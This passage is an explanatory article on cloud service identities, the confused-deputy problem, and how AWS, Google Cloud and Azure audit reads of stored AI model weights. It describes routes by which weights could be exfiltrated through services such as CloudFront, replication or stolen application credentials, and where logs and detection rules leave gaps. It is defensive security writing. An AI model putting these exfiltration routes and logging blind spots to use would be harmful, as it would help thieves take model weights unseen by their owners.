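# Cloud service identities, the confused-deputy problem and the audit trail of stored model weights

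## What are cloud service identities, and why would one read stored model weights?

A cloud service identity is an identity that a cloud provider creates or runs so that one of its services can act on customers' files and other resources. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all depend on them. When a backup runs overnight, or a hosting service loads an AI model onto its machines, the request to read the files comes from the service, not one of the customer's employees.

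Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the files that store them can run the model. The organisation that owns the weights (the owner) therefore has reason to ask which service made any given read of those files, for whom, and at whose request. Most of the evidence will come from the audit log, the cloud's record of the requests it receives.

### Files, accounts and permissions

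Owners usually keep weights in object storage, which holds files as named objects inside buckets. The three big examples are Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage, which calls its buckets containers. Each bucket belongs to an account, which Google calls a project and Microsoft a subscription. Within an account, a customer owns resources, pays for them and sets the rules about who may use them.

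Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each parameter takes one byte. The weights then take up 1 terabyte (TB). Suppose also that the owner stores them as 100 objects of 10 gigabytes each, and a program reads them in ranges of 100 megabytes so that many downloads can run at the same time. Each object then takes 100 requests, and the whole model takes 10,000. The number of requests depends heavily on the program, so one that fetched every object whole would send only 100.

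The cloud checks permissions for every one of those requests. Each request carries proof of an identity and names an action and the object to act on. In S3, for example, GetObject is the action that reads an object. The cloud compares these details with its access policies, which are written rules about who may do what to which resource. AWS denies a request unless some policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission.

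A policy can be attached to an identity or to a resource. Within one account, permission from either policy is enough, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. An owner who inspects only the bucket's policy can therefore miss a reader whose permission comes from a policy attached to its identity. A reader from another account needs permission from both the bucket's policy and the administrators of the reader's own account.

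Then there are roles. An AWS role, by the definition in AWS's *IAM roles*, is an identity that belongs to no single person and has no lasting password or key. A trust policy lists who may assume the role, and a permissions policy sets what they can do once they have. Whoever assumes it receives temporary credentials, and gives up their own permissions for as long as they use the role's. Their requests go out under the role's name, so a little information about who is behind them has already gone, or has at least moved to another log entry. (In Google Cloud and Azure the word means something else. A role there is a bundle of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity.)

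### Why services have identities of their own

A service that works on a customer's files must pass the same access check as any other user. It could use the credentials of the employee who requested the work, and some AWS services do this for a short while after a request. But a nightly backup runs while that employee is asleep, and a replication rule may still be in effect after they leave the company. Giving the service its own identity solves this. It also lets the customer limit what the service can access, which is why many AWS services require a role.

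The three providers identify their services differently. An AWS service has a service principal, a name such as cloudtrail.amazonaws.com that is the same for every customer. The service uses that name either directly or to assume a role in the customer's account. The customer writes the permissions of an ordinary service role, while AWS fixes those of a service-linked role, and the customer's administrators can view but not edit them. Google uses service agents, accounts it creates and manages so that its services can act on a customer's resources. Microsoft uses first-party applications, which it owns and which have identities in customers' directories in Entra, its sign-in system. Microsoft also calls such a directory entry a service principal, though AWS uses the term differently.

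Customers can easily overlook these identities. Google Cloud creates service agents outside the customer's projects, so they do not appear in a project's list of service accounts. Many agents receive their roles automatically, and the console's permissions page hides them unless the viewer ticks a box to include roles granted by Google. A Microsoft first-party application does not always get a service principal in the customer's directory, although it can still appear in sign-in reports. An owner's list of visible identities is therefore probably missing some that can read the bucket.

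### Ordinary reasons to read weights

The simplest reason to read stored weights is to load a model for serving. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, lets customers import their own models from files in S3. The customer creates a role that trusts bedrock.amazonaws.com and gives it permission to read the files, and AWS supplies example policies for both steps. The bucket can belong to a different account from the one that runs the import. A sample policy in AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* lets the import role list and read everything in such a bucket. A full import of the example model reads the whole terabyte.

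Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, starts from existing weights, but those weights need not be in the customer's bucket. AWS's *Create a service role for model customization* describes a role that can read training and validation data and write output files. A customer who fine-tunes a model that Bedrock already hosts would expect that role to read data rather than weights. If a training job starts from a saved model in the owner's storage, something has to read the weights from there.

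Replication copies objects from one bucket to another, for safety or to keep them closer to the machines that use them. AWS cites S3 object replication as one reason for a service to assume a role. Backup services make similar copies on a schedule. Malware scanners open objects to inspect their contents, as do tools that search storage for personal data. A scan of an entire bucket includes the weights unless a limit on file size or type excludes them.

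When a service identity reads a terabyte of weights, the read is usually legitimate. Its size is poor evidence of theft, because replication and theft both require reading all of the weights. Anyone who can set the replication destination to their own bucket can also use replication to steal them.

### Configuration logs and data-access logs

Whether such a read leaves any trace depends first on which kind of log is kept. A configuration log records changes to the set-up, such as creating a bucket, altering a policy or starting a virtual machine. A data-access log records reads and writes of the stored content. All three providers keep configuration logs automatically, but for object storage they leave data-access logs off until the customer turns them on.

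AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records "management events" by default. These do not include reads or writes of individual S3 objects, according to AWS's *WKLD.07*, which advises customers to log "data events" for any bucket with sensitive contents. CloudTrail does not log data events by default, and AWS charges extra for them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

Google distinguishes Admin Activity logs, which customers cannot switch off, from Data Access logs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Data Access logs can grow large, so they are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Reading them requires more permission than reading Admin Activity logs, so an investigator with the ordinary log-viewing role may find nothing even where entries exist.

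Azure records configuration changes in the activity log and reads of content in resource logs. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure collects resource logs only after a diagnostic setting is created. For Blob Storage, the category to select in that setting is StorageRead.

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events that CloudTrail delivers to S3, so logging the 10,000 reads in the example costs about one cent, plus the cost of storing the log. A company that loads the model a thousand times a day would generate 10 million events and pay about $10 a day, which is little compared with the price of the machines that run a trillion-parameter model. The bigger problem is that somebody has to switch the log on beforehand, because turning it on after a theft does not recover the missing entries.

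The configuration log is still useful. Setting up an import job or a replication rule changes the configuration, so the log may record who did it even if there is no entry for the read. But Microsoft deletes activity-log entries after 90 days unless the customer has exported them, and CloudTrail's free event history covers only the most recent 90 days.

Whether an owner can see reads of its weights also depends on whose account holds them. Google, for instance, writes Data Access log entries to the project whose data was accessed. This helps an owner who runs that project, but is much less useful to one whose weights are in an account run by the cloud provider. Bedrock has such accounts for the companies whose models it sells. AWS's *Data protection* describes one "Model Deployment Account" per model provider in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates and the model provider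 cannot access. A model provider could therefore turn on every log in its own account and still see no entry when someone reads the copy in Bedrock's account.

### Four questions for every log

The purpose of audit logs, in Google Cloud's phrase, is to answer "who did what, where, and when?" When an employee reads a file directly, "who" has one answer. When a service reads it, there are at least three: the service itself, the customer or resource it was working for, and whoever started the work. Google Cloud concedes in its own documentation that it can be hard to tell from a service agent's log entries on whose behalf the agent acted, and why. It is more useful, then, to break the matter up and put these questions to each log:

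1. Does the log hold an entry for the read?
2. Does the entry name the service?
3. Does it name the customer, account or resource for which the service acted?
4. Does it name the initiator, that is, the person, account or job whose request set the service going?

Suppose an engineer starts a Bedrock import of the example model. A complete log would have an entry for each of the 10,000 reads, and each entry could be traced to Bedrock, the owner's account, the import job and the engineer. Entries that named only Bedrock would be accurate but of very little use to an investigator.

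### Three routes of misuse

The value of each answer depends on how the misuse happened. An intruder may have stolen credentials for the owner's account that let them configure services but not read the weights. They can then set up a job in which the service reads the files for them. A replication rule that points to their own bucket would give them the files, while an import job might give them only a running copy of the model to query.

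Loosely written roles make this easier. *Bedrock'n'role*, a post by the cloud-security company Plerion, describes roles for Bedrock agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks) that any agent in the same account can assume, including agents the roles weren't intended for. The post isn't about weight files, but AWS's example trust policy for model import is similarly broad, because it ends in a wildcard that admits every import job in the named account. Restricting the role to the owner's account doesn't help, because the intruder's job runs in that account. The log would show the expected service and account. Only the initiator's name could reveal the intruder, and even that might be the name of the employee whose credentials they stole.

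Another customer of the same cloud might instead steer the service from their own account. This is possible because, as AWS's *The confused deputy problem* puts it, a bucket policy that trusts a service principal authorises the service and not the person who configured it. The service is then a confused deputy, a program that someone manipulates into using its authority for their own ends. It would have acted for a stranger's account, so knowing which account that was gives the owner a good lead even if the log doesn't name a person.

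The remaining possibility is that someone inside the provider, or an outsider who has obtained the provider's credentials, uses the identity directly rather than steering the service. Customers can do little about those credentials. In Entra, the secrets with which an application proves its identity belong to the application's definition, which exists only in the application's home directory. For Microsoft's own applications, Microsoft runs that directory.

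Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes a risk from applications that belong to other organisations. An attacker who breaks into the outside organisation's directory might steal the application's credentials or add new ones, and then sign in as the application in every customer's directory where it is present. Conditional Access, the Entra feature that restricts sign-ins by network address and other conditions, does not apply to these applications. The paper covers foreign applications in general and is not evidence that Microsoft guards its own secrets badly, but a customer of Microsoft's services is in much the same position because someone else holds the credentials. A read made with credentials an attacker had stolen or added may have no customer's job behind it. The log entry could then name the service correctly but have no true initiator to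 record, and the owner would have to ask the provider who was using the identity.

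## What is the confused-deputy problem, and how do clouds guard against it?

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The idea is older than cloud computing. Hardy took it from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls his account nearly true, with inessential details changed.

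### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also had it write statistics on which language features people used to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

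SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing records. A customer learned the name, ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed the request because the compiler had its license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to change the compiler for each new one. The debugging code was correct when the programmers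 wrote it and became wrong when they granted the license, even though the code itself had not changed.

According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler had permissions from two sources, the customer and the license, and could not specify which it was using for which file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

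### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the problem to four conditions. Let U be a user and D a deputy, and let a privilege be a pair (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. U does not have the privilege (o, r);
2. D does have it;
3. U sends a request to D; and
4. D performs o on r as a consequence of that request.

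At Tymshare, o was writing and r was BILL. In a theft of model weights, o is reading and r is the set of weight files.

These conditions also fit a lot of desirable behaviour. Each normal run of Hardy's compiler, made at a customer's request, wrote to STAT, which the customer presumably had no permission to write. Similarly, a visitor to a public website cannot read the company's storage directly, but the visitor's click causes the web service to read it. Taken literally, the definition covers situations where a deputy might be misused. Identifying actual misuse would require a further condition about whose requests the resource's owner meant the deputy to serve.

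In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk build something like this into their definition. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every memory location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot influence the final value or the attacker could have written that value directly. They then exempt any part of a program that its author has marked as knowingly acting for someone else. For instance, a compiler that bills by the size of a customer's source file has to let the customer influence the billing file, which is not an attack. The definition covers only writes, whereas stealing weights means reading them, so their results apply here only by analogy.

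### Why access lists invite the problem

Hardy's subtitle was "or why capabilities might have been invented", and people have cited his compiler example ever since in the debate between access control lists and capabilities. An access control list is attached to a resource and names the identities that may use it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it.

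Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, blame the confused-deputy problem on what they call ambient authority, or authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door with no key that opens by itself when the right person walks up. A Unix program uses ambient authority when it opens a file, because it names the file but doesn't choose a credential, and the request either succeeds or fails.

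An access list stores the permission with the file, so programs must refer to the file separately, usually by name. The name and the permission can then come from different people. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the name BILL, and the license supplied the permission to write to it. Miller and colleagues argue that passing names and permissions separately and then recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies. Under a capability system, the compiler would have held a capability for STAT, and the customer would have had to supply another for the debugging file. The customer had no capability for BILL and so could not have made the compiler write to it.

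*ACLs Don't* (2009) argues that access lists cannot give correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost from one message to the next. This argument applies closely to clouds. When an AWS service reads a bucket, the parties include at least the bucket's owner, the service, and whoever configured the service. If the request carries only the service's name, S3 cannot determine whether the owner or a stranger configured the service.

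### What capabilities leave unsolved

Capability advocates do not claim to have eliminated the problem. Miller and colleagues concede that a program that tries every key it holds until one works can still be misused. In the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026), Alan Karp asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems prevent the attack. William Leslie replied that a deputy can always put its capabilities in a table and let a client choose one, which brings back the separate names. Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, said the guarantee holds loosely for a deputy that uses only capabilities to identify resources. He called that a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not meet, though he thinks most of those are safe in practice.

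Rajani and colleagues prove a related limit. In their model, capabilities stop an attacker from passing the deputy a reference to a protected location, but not from influencing what the deputy does with a reference it already holds. For example, a deputy might copy a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. They find restrictions under which capabilities prevent every attack, but they say these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where each value came from works better but is somewhat slower. In a rough parallel from cloud storage, an intruder who changes the destination of an existing replication rule doesn't need to supply the name of the weights, because the service already has both the name and the permission.

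Gallo objects that a capability connects permission to purpose for only one step, whereas a modern request may pass through several services. He proposes that every request carry a set of privileges that can shrink but never grow. If C₀ is the set that the initiator selected at the start and Cᵢ is the set at step i, each step must satisfy Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. It follows almost immediately that Cₙ ⊆ C₀, so no later service can use a privilege that was missing at the start. The difficult part is producing unforgeable evidence that each step continues the one before, which Gallo leaves to a companion design. Such evidence would also let an investigator trace the read back to the initiator.

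The three big clouds check identities against policies, so they use the access-list approach. Their guards mostly add some of the missing information to that check.

### One vendor, many customers

In the simpler cloud case, suppose the owner of some weights hires an outside vendor to monitor its AWS account. The owner creates a role, writes a trust policy that lets the vendor's account assume it, and sends the vendor the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the identifier that AWS gives to each resource. The vendor has similar arrangements with many other customers.

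One of those customers is dishonest. It learns or guesses the ARN of the owner's role, which is not a secret, and gives it to the vendor as its own. The vendor then assumes the role and works on the owner's resources for the wrong customer. Like the name BILL, the ARN identifies something that the person who supplied it had no right to use.

AWS's remedy is the external ID, a unique identifier that the vendor gives each customer. The customer who owns the role adds a condition to its trust policy that requires their own ID. In AWS's example, the owner's ID is 12345 and a dishonest customer's is 67890. When the dishonest customer submits the role's stolen ARN, the vendor tries to assume the role with 67890, because it is acting for that customer. AWS refuses the request because the trust policy requires 12345.

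The vendor has to choose these identifiers and keep control of them. If customers could choose their own, the dishonest one could claim 12345. The check also depends on the vendor attaching the right identifier to each request, so it does not protect against the vendor itself or anyone who has taken over its systems.

### A bucket that trusts a service

The same thing can happen when the deputy is one of AWS's own services. Security Risk Advisors' *An Overview of Deputies in AWS* (2024) works through a case with CloudFront, which delivers files to users over the web. A customer sets up a CloudFront "distribution" and tells it which bucket to fetch files from. The attack goes as follows:

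1. An administrator puts files in a bucket and writes a bucket policy that lets the CloudFront service principal read them, with no further condition.
2. The administrator creates a distribution that fetches from the bucket.
3. An attacker with a separate AWS account creates another distribution and points it at the same bucket.
4. The attacker requests a file through the new distribution. CloudFront fetches it, because the bucket's policy admits CloudFront, and delivers it to the attacker.

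The attacker needs no credentials from the victim's account. They do need to know the names of the bucket and each file, but these aren't reliably secret, and programs often save large models under numbered file names that are easy to guess. For the example model in the previous section, 100 correct names would be enough to download the whole terabyte.

The case is an illustration, not a report of a theft, and most owners have no reason to put a private model behind CloudFront. But the weakness is in the policy, and the same mistake is possible with other services. In AWS's own example, a bucket whose policy lets CloudTrail write to it without conditions will accept logs from a stranger's account. This is a nuisance, but it doesn't let the stranger read anything.

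### Source conditions

AWS services can attach information to their requests about the resource, account and organisation for which they are acting. (An organisation here is a group of AWS accounts under common management.) The owner can then write source conditions, rules that admit a service only when these values are the expected ones. There are four condition keys:

| Condition key | What the owner names | Who can still direct the service at the bucket |
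|---|---|---|
| aws:SourceArn | One resource, such as a single distribution | Anyone who can reconfigure that resource |
| aws:SourceAccount | One account | Anyone who can configure the service in that account |
| aws:SourceOrgPaths | One branch of an organisation | Anyone who can do so in an account on that branch |
| aws:SourceOrgID | A whole organisation | Anyone who can do so in any of its accounts |

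In the CloudFront case, a condition with the ARN of the administrator's distribution stops the attack. The stranger's distribution has a different ARN, so S3 denies the read. AWS gives a similar policy for AppStream, its service for streaming desktop software. That policy lets AppStream read one script file on behalf of one named group of machines.

AWS calls the full ARN the most effective protection, but it also takes the most work, since somebody has to update the policy whenever a new resource needs access. AWS added the two organisation keys because lists of individual accounts and resources had become hard to manage in large companies. With these keys, however, a misconfigured or compromised account anywhere in the organisation can direct the service at the bucket.

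AWS's *Preventing cross-service confused deputy problems* recommends using aws:SourceArn and aws:SourceAccount together, partly because some ARNs don't contain an account number. The ARN of an S3 bucket identifies it only by name. If the owner deletes the bucket and a stranger takes over the name, a rule that also names the owner's account will still block access through the stranger's bucket.

The conditions also have to go in the right policy. According to AWS, aws:SourceAccount is available only when a service principal makes the call directly. Bedrock's import jobs read weights through a role in the customer's account, so those reads come from the role and don't include the key. The condition therefore belongs in the role's trust policy, because Bedrock directly makes the request to assume the role. Putting the condition only in the bucket policy doesn't guard against services that read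 the bucket through a role.

### A rule for the whole organisation

Adding conditions to every bucket policy is tedious, and somebody will eventually forget one. A resource control policy lets an organisation set an upper limit on access to the resources in its accounts, whatever the individual bucket policies allow. It doesn't grant access, so another policy, attached to either the bucket or the reader, must still do that.

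The example that AWS publishes for S3 denies a request when three things are true together:

- an AWS service principal is making the request;
- the request has a value for aws:SourceAccount; and
- aws:SourceOrgID is missing or differs from the organisation's own identifier.

The results for different kinds of request are as follows:

| Request | aws:SourceAccount | aws:SourceOrgID | Effect of the example policy |
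|---|---|---|---|
| Service acting for an account in the organisation | Present | Matches | No denial |
| Service acting for an account in another organisation | Present | Differs | Denial |
| Service acting for an account in no organisation | Present | Absent | Denial |
| Service request with no source account | Absent | Absent | No denial |
| Request from an ordinary user or role | Absent | Absent | No denial |

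The policy applies only to requests that include aws:SourceAccount because some service integrations do not use the source keys and would otherwise stop working. AWS tests for the account rather than the organisation because some accounts belong to no organisation. A request from an outsider with such an account would have no organisation identifier, so a policy that applied only to requests with that identifier would not block it.

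This leaves a gap when a service does not supply aws:SourceAccount and a bucket admits that service unconditionally, because the example policy will not stop a stranger from directing the service at the bucket. A condition in the bucket's own policy is stricter. If that policy allows a service only when aws:SourceAccount equals a given account number, a request with no value fails to match and the permission does not apply. An owner of valuable weights should therefore want both, with the organisation's policy as a backstop for buckets whose own policies lack the condition.

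Resource control policies have other exceptions. According to AWS, they do not affect resources in the management account, from which a company runs its organisation, so that is a bad place to keep weights. They also do not restrict calls made through service-linked roles, whose permissions AWS fixes. An answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer forum, and Native, a cloud-security software vendor, both list this exception.

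Coverage is growing but incomplete. AWS launched the policies with support for five services, among them S3 and the Key Management Service, which holds encryption keys. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* counted 44 entries on AWS's list in August 2026, but Bedrock was not one of them. A company can thus put an organisation-wide limit on the bucket that holds its weights but not, by this means, on the imported copy in Bedrock. (The Key Management Service also has a protection of its own, which tests the "encryption context" attached to a resource.)

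### Why strangers cannot borrow service-linked roles

Service-linked roles look vulnerable at first because their trust policies name a service principal that all customers share, and customers cannot edit those policies to add a source condition. A stranger might hope to set up the service in their own account and tell it to use another customer's role.

A permission called iam:PassRole prevents this, according to Security Risk Advisors. Anyone who configures a service to use a role must hold iam:PassRole for that role, and the permission cannot extend to a role in another account. The stranger's attempt therefore fails when they try to pass the role to the service, even though the role's trust policy would have let the service assume it. AWS checks the person configuring the service, a check that was missing when the compiler opened BILL.

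### Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud provides part of the protection through the way it assigns identities. For many services, it creates a separate service agent for each project and puts the project's number in the agent's address. If a bucket's owner lets the agent of Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, read the bucket, only one project's agent gets that permission. A stranger using Vertex AI in another project works through a different agent, which the bucket's policy does not allow to read it. This makes the CloudFront mistake harder to make, because customers do not all share a single service name that the owner might trust.

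Some Google services also let the customer choose which ordinary service account a job runs as. Whoever starts the job needs permission to act as that account, a check much like iam:PassRole. An owner can create an account that can read one set of weights and allow only a few people to attach it to jobs.

Google's VPC Service Controls restricts where data can go. An administrator draws a perimeter around a set of projects, and the covered services block requests that cross it unless a rule allows them, even if the requester has all the right permissions. This would stop an intruder from copying weights from a protected bucket to a bucket in an outside project. A source condition can't stop someone already inside the account from doing that. The intruder could still copy the weights to another project within the perimeter and look for a way out from there.

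Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the resource instance rule, part of the firewall on a storage account, the Azure resource that contains a customer's blob containers. The rule admits one instance of an Azure service, such as a single machine-learning workspace, much as aws:SourceArn admits a single distribution. Once through the firewall, the workspace still needs a role on the data, which the customer usually grants to the workspace's managed identity, an Entra identity that Azure runs for it. Azure also offers a broader firewall exception for a list of trusted Microsoft services.

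### What gets past the guards

All of these checks work better against someone outside the owner's account than against someone with access to it. The intruder from the previous section, who stole credentials for configuring services in the owner's account, passes any check on the account or organisation. A rule that names a single resource is narrower, but it doesn't help if those credentials also let the intruder reconfigure that resource. On Google Cloud, the intruder's job runs through the right project's agent, and on Azure, the request can come from the approved workspace.

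The owner can reduce this risk by limiting who may pass powerful roles to services. AWS's documentation, as quoted by Security Risk Advisors, gives the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to use S3 but can pass a service a role that is. The service will then use S3 on her behalf. The firm considers the danger somewhat limited, since an attacker usually has little control over the details of the service's requests. This limit protects weights less, because a thief needs to control only the source and destination of the copy.

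AWS forward access sessions avoid the problem differently, by having a service make its further requests with the caller's permissions. If Alice cannot read the weights, neither can the service while it acts for her. But these sessions are time-limited and begin only with a user's request, so they cannot replace service identities for scheduled work.

Misuse by someone inside the provider is even harder to guard against. The AWS service that makes the request supplies the source values to S3, and the owner cannot check them independently. Somebody who controlled the service from inside AWS could presumably supply the account number that the policy expects. Google likewise runs its service agents, and Microsoft runs both the storage firewall and the managed identities that pass through it. If someone at a provider misused a service in this way, the owner's policies would probably treat the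 read as legitimate. Gallo's scheme does not cover this case either, since it assumes that nobody has compromised the system that checks the evidence.

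## How do AWS services reach customer data, and what does CloudTrail record?

An AWS service can reach a customer's data in four ways. It can make a request under its own name, assume a role in the customer's account, or use the permissions of the person who called it. It can also do the work inside AWS, without sending a request that the customer's policies would check. CloudTrail records each of these differently, and sometimes it has no entry for the step that copied the data.

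### Switching the log on

Every AWS account has an Event history page that lists recent activity without any set-up. After a suspected theft, an investigator may find there that a service assumed a role, because AWS records role assumptions by default. The page won't show reads of weights stored in S3, because reading an S3 object is a data event and Event history excludes data events, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*.

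To get these entries, the owner must create either a trail, which delivers log files to a bucket, or an event data store, which is a searchable database in CloudTrail Lake, and then select S3 objects for logging. Customers receive entries for object reads only if they have made this selection, although AWS states that CloudTrail "captures all API calls for Amazon S3 as events". Even then, according to AWS, the entries may take a few hours to start.

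Logging one full read of the example model costs about a cent. Busy buckets cost more, and AWS suggests reducing the cost by logging only objects whose names start with a given prefix and by excluding HeadObject, a request that returns an object's metadata without its contents. Neither filter removes reads of the weights from the log, as long as the prefix covers the weights.

Filtering by identity is riskier, because an owner might exclude the role that loads the model a thousand times a day, which is also the role an intruder would most like to use. Event data stores have been able to select data events by the caller's identity since November 2024, according to AWS's *Document history*. The exclusion seems to work. The Japanese cloud company Classmethod tested a similar filter on another type of event in *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity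 Events* (2026). An unfiltered request reached the log in about five minutes, while a request from the excluded role had not appeared after 21 minutes.

### The fields that identify a caller

Each CloudTrail entry gives the action in a field called eventName and describes the caller in a block called userIdentity. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines the fields in that block. These are the ones that matter most for service identities:

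| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| type | The kind of caller: IAMUser for a named user, AssumedRole for someone using a role, AWSAccount for another account, AWSService for an AWS service |
| arn | The identifier of the user or of the role session |
| accountId | The account that owns the identity whose permissions the caller used |
| sessionIssuer | The role or user that the temporary credentials came from |
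| invokedBy | The AWS service that made the request |
| sourceIdentity | A text label for the person or program that originally assumed the role |
| inScopeOf | For some services, the resource and account connected with the request |

The invokedBy field appears only when an AWS service made the request, so it is a good place to start a search, but it doesn't show how the service got its permission. In their 2024 overview, Security Risk Advisors treat the field as the mark of a forward access session, in which the service uses the caller's permissions. AWS's definition also covers service principals, service roles and service-linked roles, so an investigator has to read invokedBy together with type and sessionIssuer.

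CloudTrail normally records the caller's IP address, but when the caller is an AWS service, it records only a name such as ec2.amazonaws.com, or "AWS Internal" followed by a number. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the entry also omits the usual details of the encrypted connection when a service makes the call on a customer's behalf.

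### A service acting under its own name

In the CloudFront case from the previous section, the bucket policy admits the service principal, so CloudFront reads the files directly. The log entry for one such read would look roughly like this (the record is an illustration based on AWS's field definitions):

```
eventSource:             s3.amazonaws.com
eventName:               GetObject
userIdentity.type:       AWSService
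userIdentity.invokedBy:  cloudfront.amazonaws.com
sourceIPAddress:         cloudfront.amazonaws.com
bucketName:              example-weights
key:                     model-001-of-100
```

With data events switched on, CloudTrail records the read in an entry that names CloudFront, which answers two of the four questions. These fields don't identify the distribution that requested the file or the account that owns the distribution, so reads through a stranger's distribution would look the same as reads through the file owner's. They also don't identify the initiator, who requested the file from CloudFront.

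A bucket owner that keeps the logs of its own CloudFront distribution can check whether each fetch from the bucket has a matching request in them. Fetches with no match might come from somebody else's distribution. To do the same check for another service, the owner would need a similar second record.

Detection rules can also ignore entries of this kind. detection.fyi's *AWS S3 Credential File Retrieved from Bucket* reproduces a rule for Elastic's security software that looks for downloads of private keys and password files from S3. The rule skips any read whose identity type is AWSService. This presumably reduces false alarms, but a thief who fetched the same files through CloudFront would not trigger the rule. A rule for weights with the same exclusion would miss the attack in the example.

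### A service acting through a role

When an engineer imports a model into Bedrock, the service assumes a role and then reads the files with it. This leaves two kinds of entry in the account that owns the role. Again as an illustration, the role assumption would look like this:

```
eventName:                AssumeRole
userIdentity.type:        AWSService
userIdentity.invokedBy:   bedrock.amazonaws.com
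requestParameters:        role/WeightsImport
```

Each read would then look like this:

```
eventName:                GetObject
userIdentity.type:        AssumedRole
userIdentity.arn:         assumed-role/WeightsImport/[session name]
userIdentity.accountId:   111122223333
sessionIssuer:            role/WeightsImport
userIdentity.invokedBy:   bedrock.amazonaws.com
```

This record is better than the one for CloudFront because it names the service and the role. Security Risk Advisors point out that it is also easy to search for, since everything the service does with the role appears under the role's name. They show the same pattern for a service-linked role that EC2 Spot Fleet, a service that rents out spare computing capacity, uses to start virtual machines. An owner can make the name more informative by creating a separate role for each model or project. For example, if a role called WeightsImport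 can read only one model and serves one team, its name in the record points to that model and team.

Investigators can often tie the reads to a particular role assumption. AWS issues a temporary key each time a caller assumes a role, and later log entries can include that key's identifier in the accessKeyId field. If the AssumeRole entry lists the same identifier as the 10,000 reads, all of them belong to that session. But AWS warns that accessKeyId may be missing or blank for security reasons. The entries may also be out of order in the log files, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*, so investigators need to sort them by time first.

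The account number belongs to the account that owns the role, but the service could in principle be working for a different account. If a stranger got Bedrock to use the owner's role for the stranger's own job, the reads would show the owner's account number, 111122223333, just as they would for a legitimate import. The iam:PassRole check should prevent this, but if it failed, these fields would not show it.

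The log entries for the reads also don't show which engineer started the import job. To find out, an investigator has to find the entry for the request that created the job, which CloudTrail should have under the engineer's name, and match it to the reads by role and time. This is fairly easy if the role is used for one import a week, but much harder if 20 people use it every day, unless the service puts a job identifier in the session name.

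When an outside vendor uses AWS's temporary delegated access, which lets another company work in a customer's account for a limited time, CloudTrail records the vendor's account number in a field called invokedByDelegate. If the vendor uses an ordinary role instead, it appears in the AssumeRole entry as another AWS account.

### Where the engineer's name drops out

An AWS administrator can require anyone who assumes a role to supply a source identity, a label of 2 to 64 characters such as a user name. The person can't change the label during the session, and it stays attached to their requests even if they use that role to assume another.

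Suppose an engineer, Diego, assumes a developer role and then uses it to assume a production role. If his source identity is set to "Diego" when he assumes the first role, CloudTrail records that name for everything he does with either role. AWS does not verify the source identity, so the administrator has to control how it is set, for example with a policy that accepts only the user's own name.

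According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, CloudTrail does not capture source identity when a service or service-linked role acts on behalf of a federated or workforce identity (someone who signs in through their company's directory or another outside system). If Diego starts a Bedrock import, the CloudTrail record of his request to create the job can include his name, but the records of Bedrock's reads of the weights will not.

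This makes sense because Diego hasn't assumed the import role himself. He has asked Bedrock to assume it, and Bedrock starts its own new session. An owner therefore can't rely on source identity alone to trace reads by services, even if every employee uses it properly. The owner also needs to keep the entries for job creation for as long as the entries for the reads.

### Forward access sessions

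In a forward access session, AWS makes a time-limited copy of the caller's credentials and gives it to the service, according to Security Risk Advisors. Their example is CloudHSM, which runs hardware for storing encryption keys. When a user creates a CloudHSM cluster, the service needs a network connection in the user's account, so it uses the user's permissions to request one.

AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives an example closer to stored weights. Suppose a role called data-reader downloads an object that S3 has encrypted with a key from the Key Management Service:

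1. The role asks S3 for the object.
2. S3 checks that the role may read it.
3. S3 asks the Key Management Service to decrypt the object, using the role's permissions.
4. The Key Management Service checks that the role may use the key.

The download fails if either check fails. A service that receives a forwarded request can forward another request, and the original caller needs permission at every step.

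Some services read S3 itself this way. AWS gives an example policy for Athena, which runs database queries on files in S3. The policy lets a role read objects either from the company's own network or through Athena. Nobody would normally run a database query on model weights, but the example shows what kind of entry to expect:

```
eventName:               GetObject
userIdentity.type:       AssumedRole
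userIdentity.arn:        assumed-role/data-reader/diego
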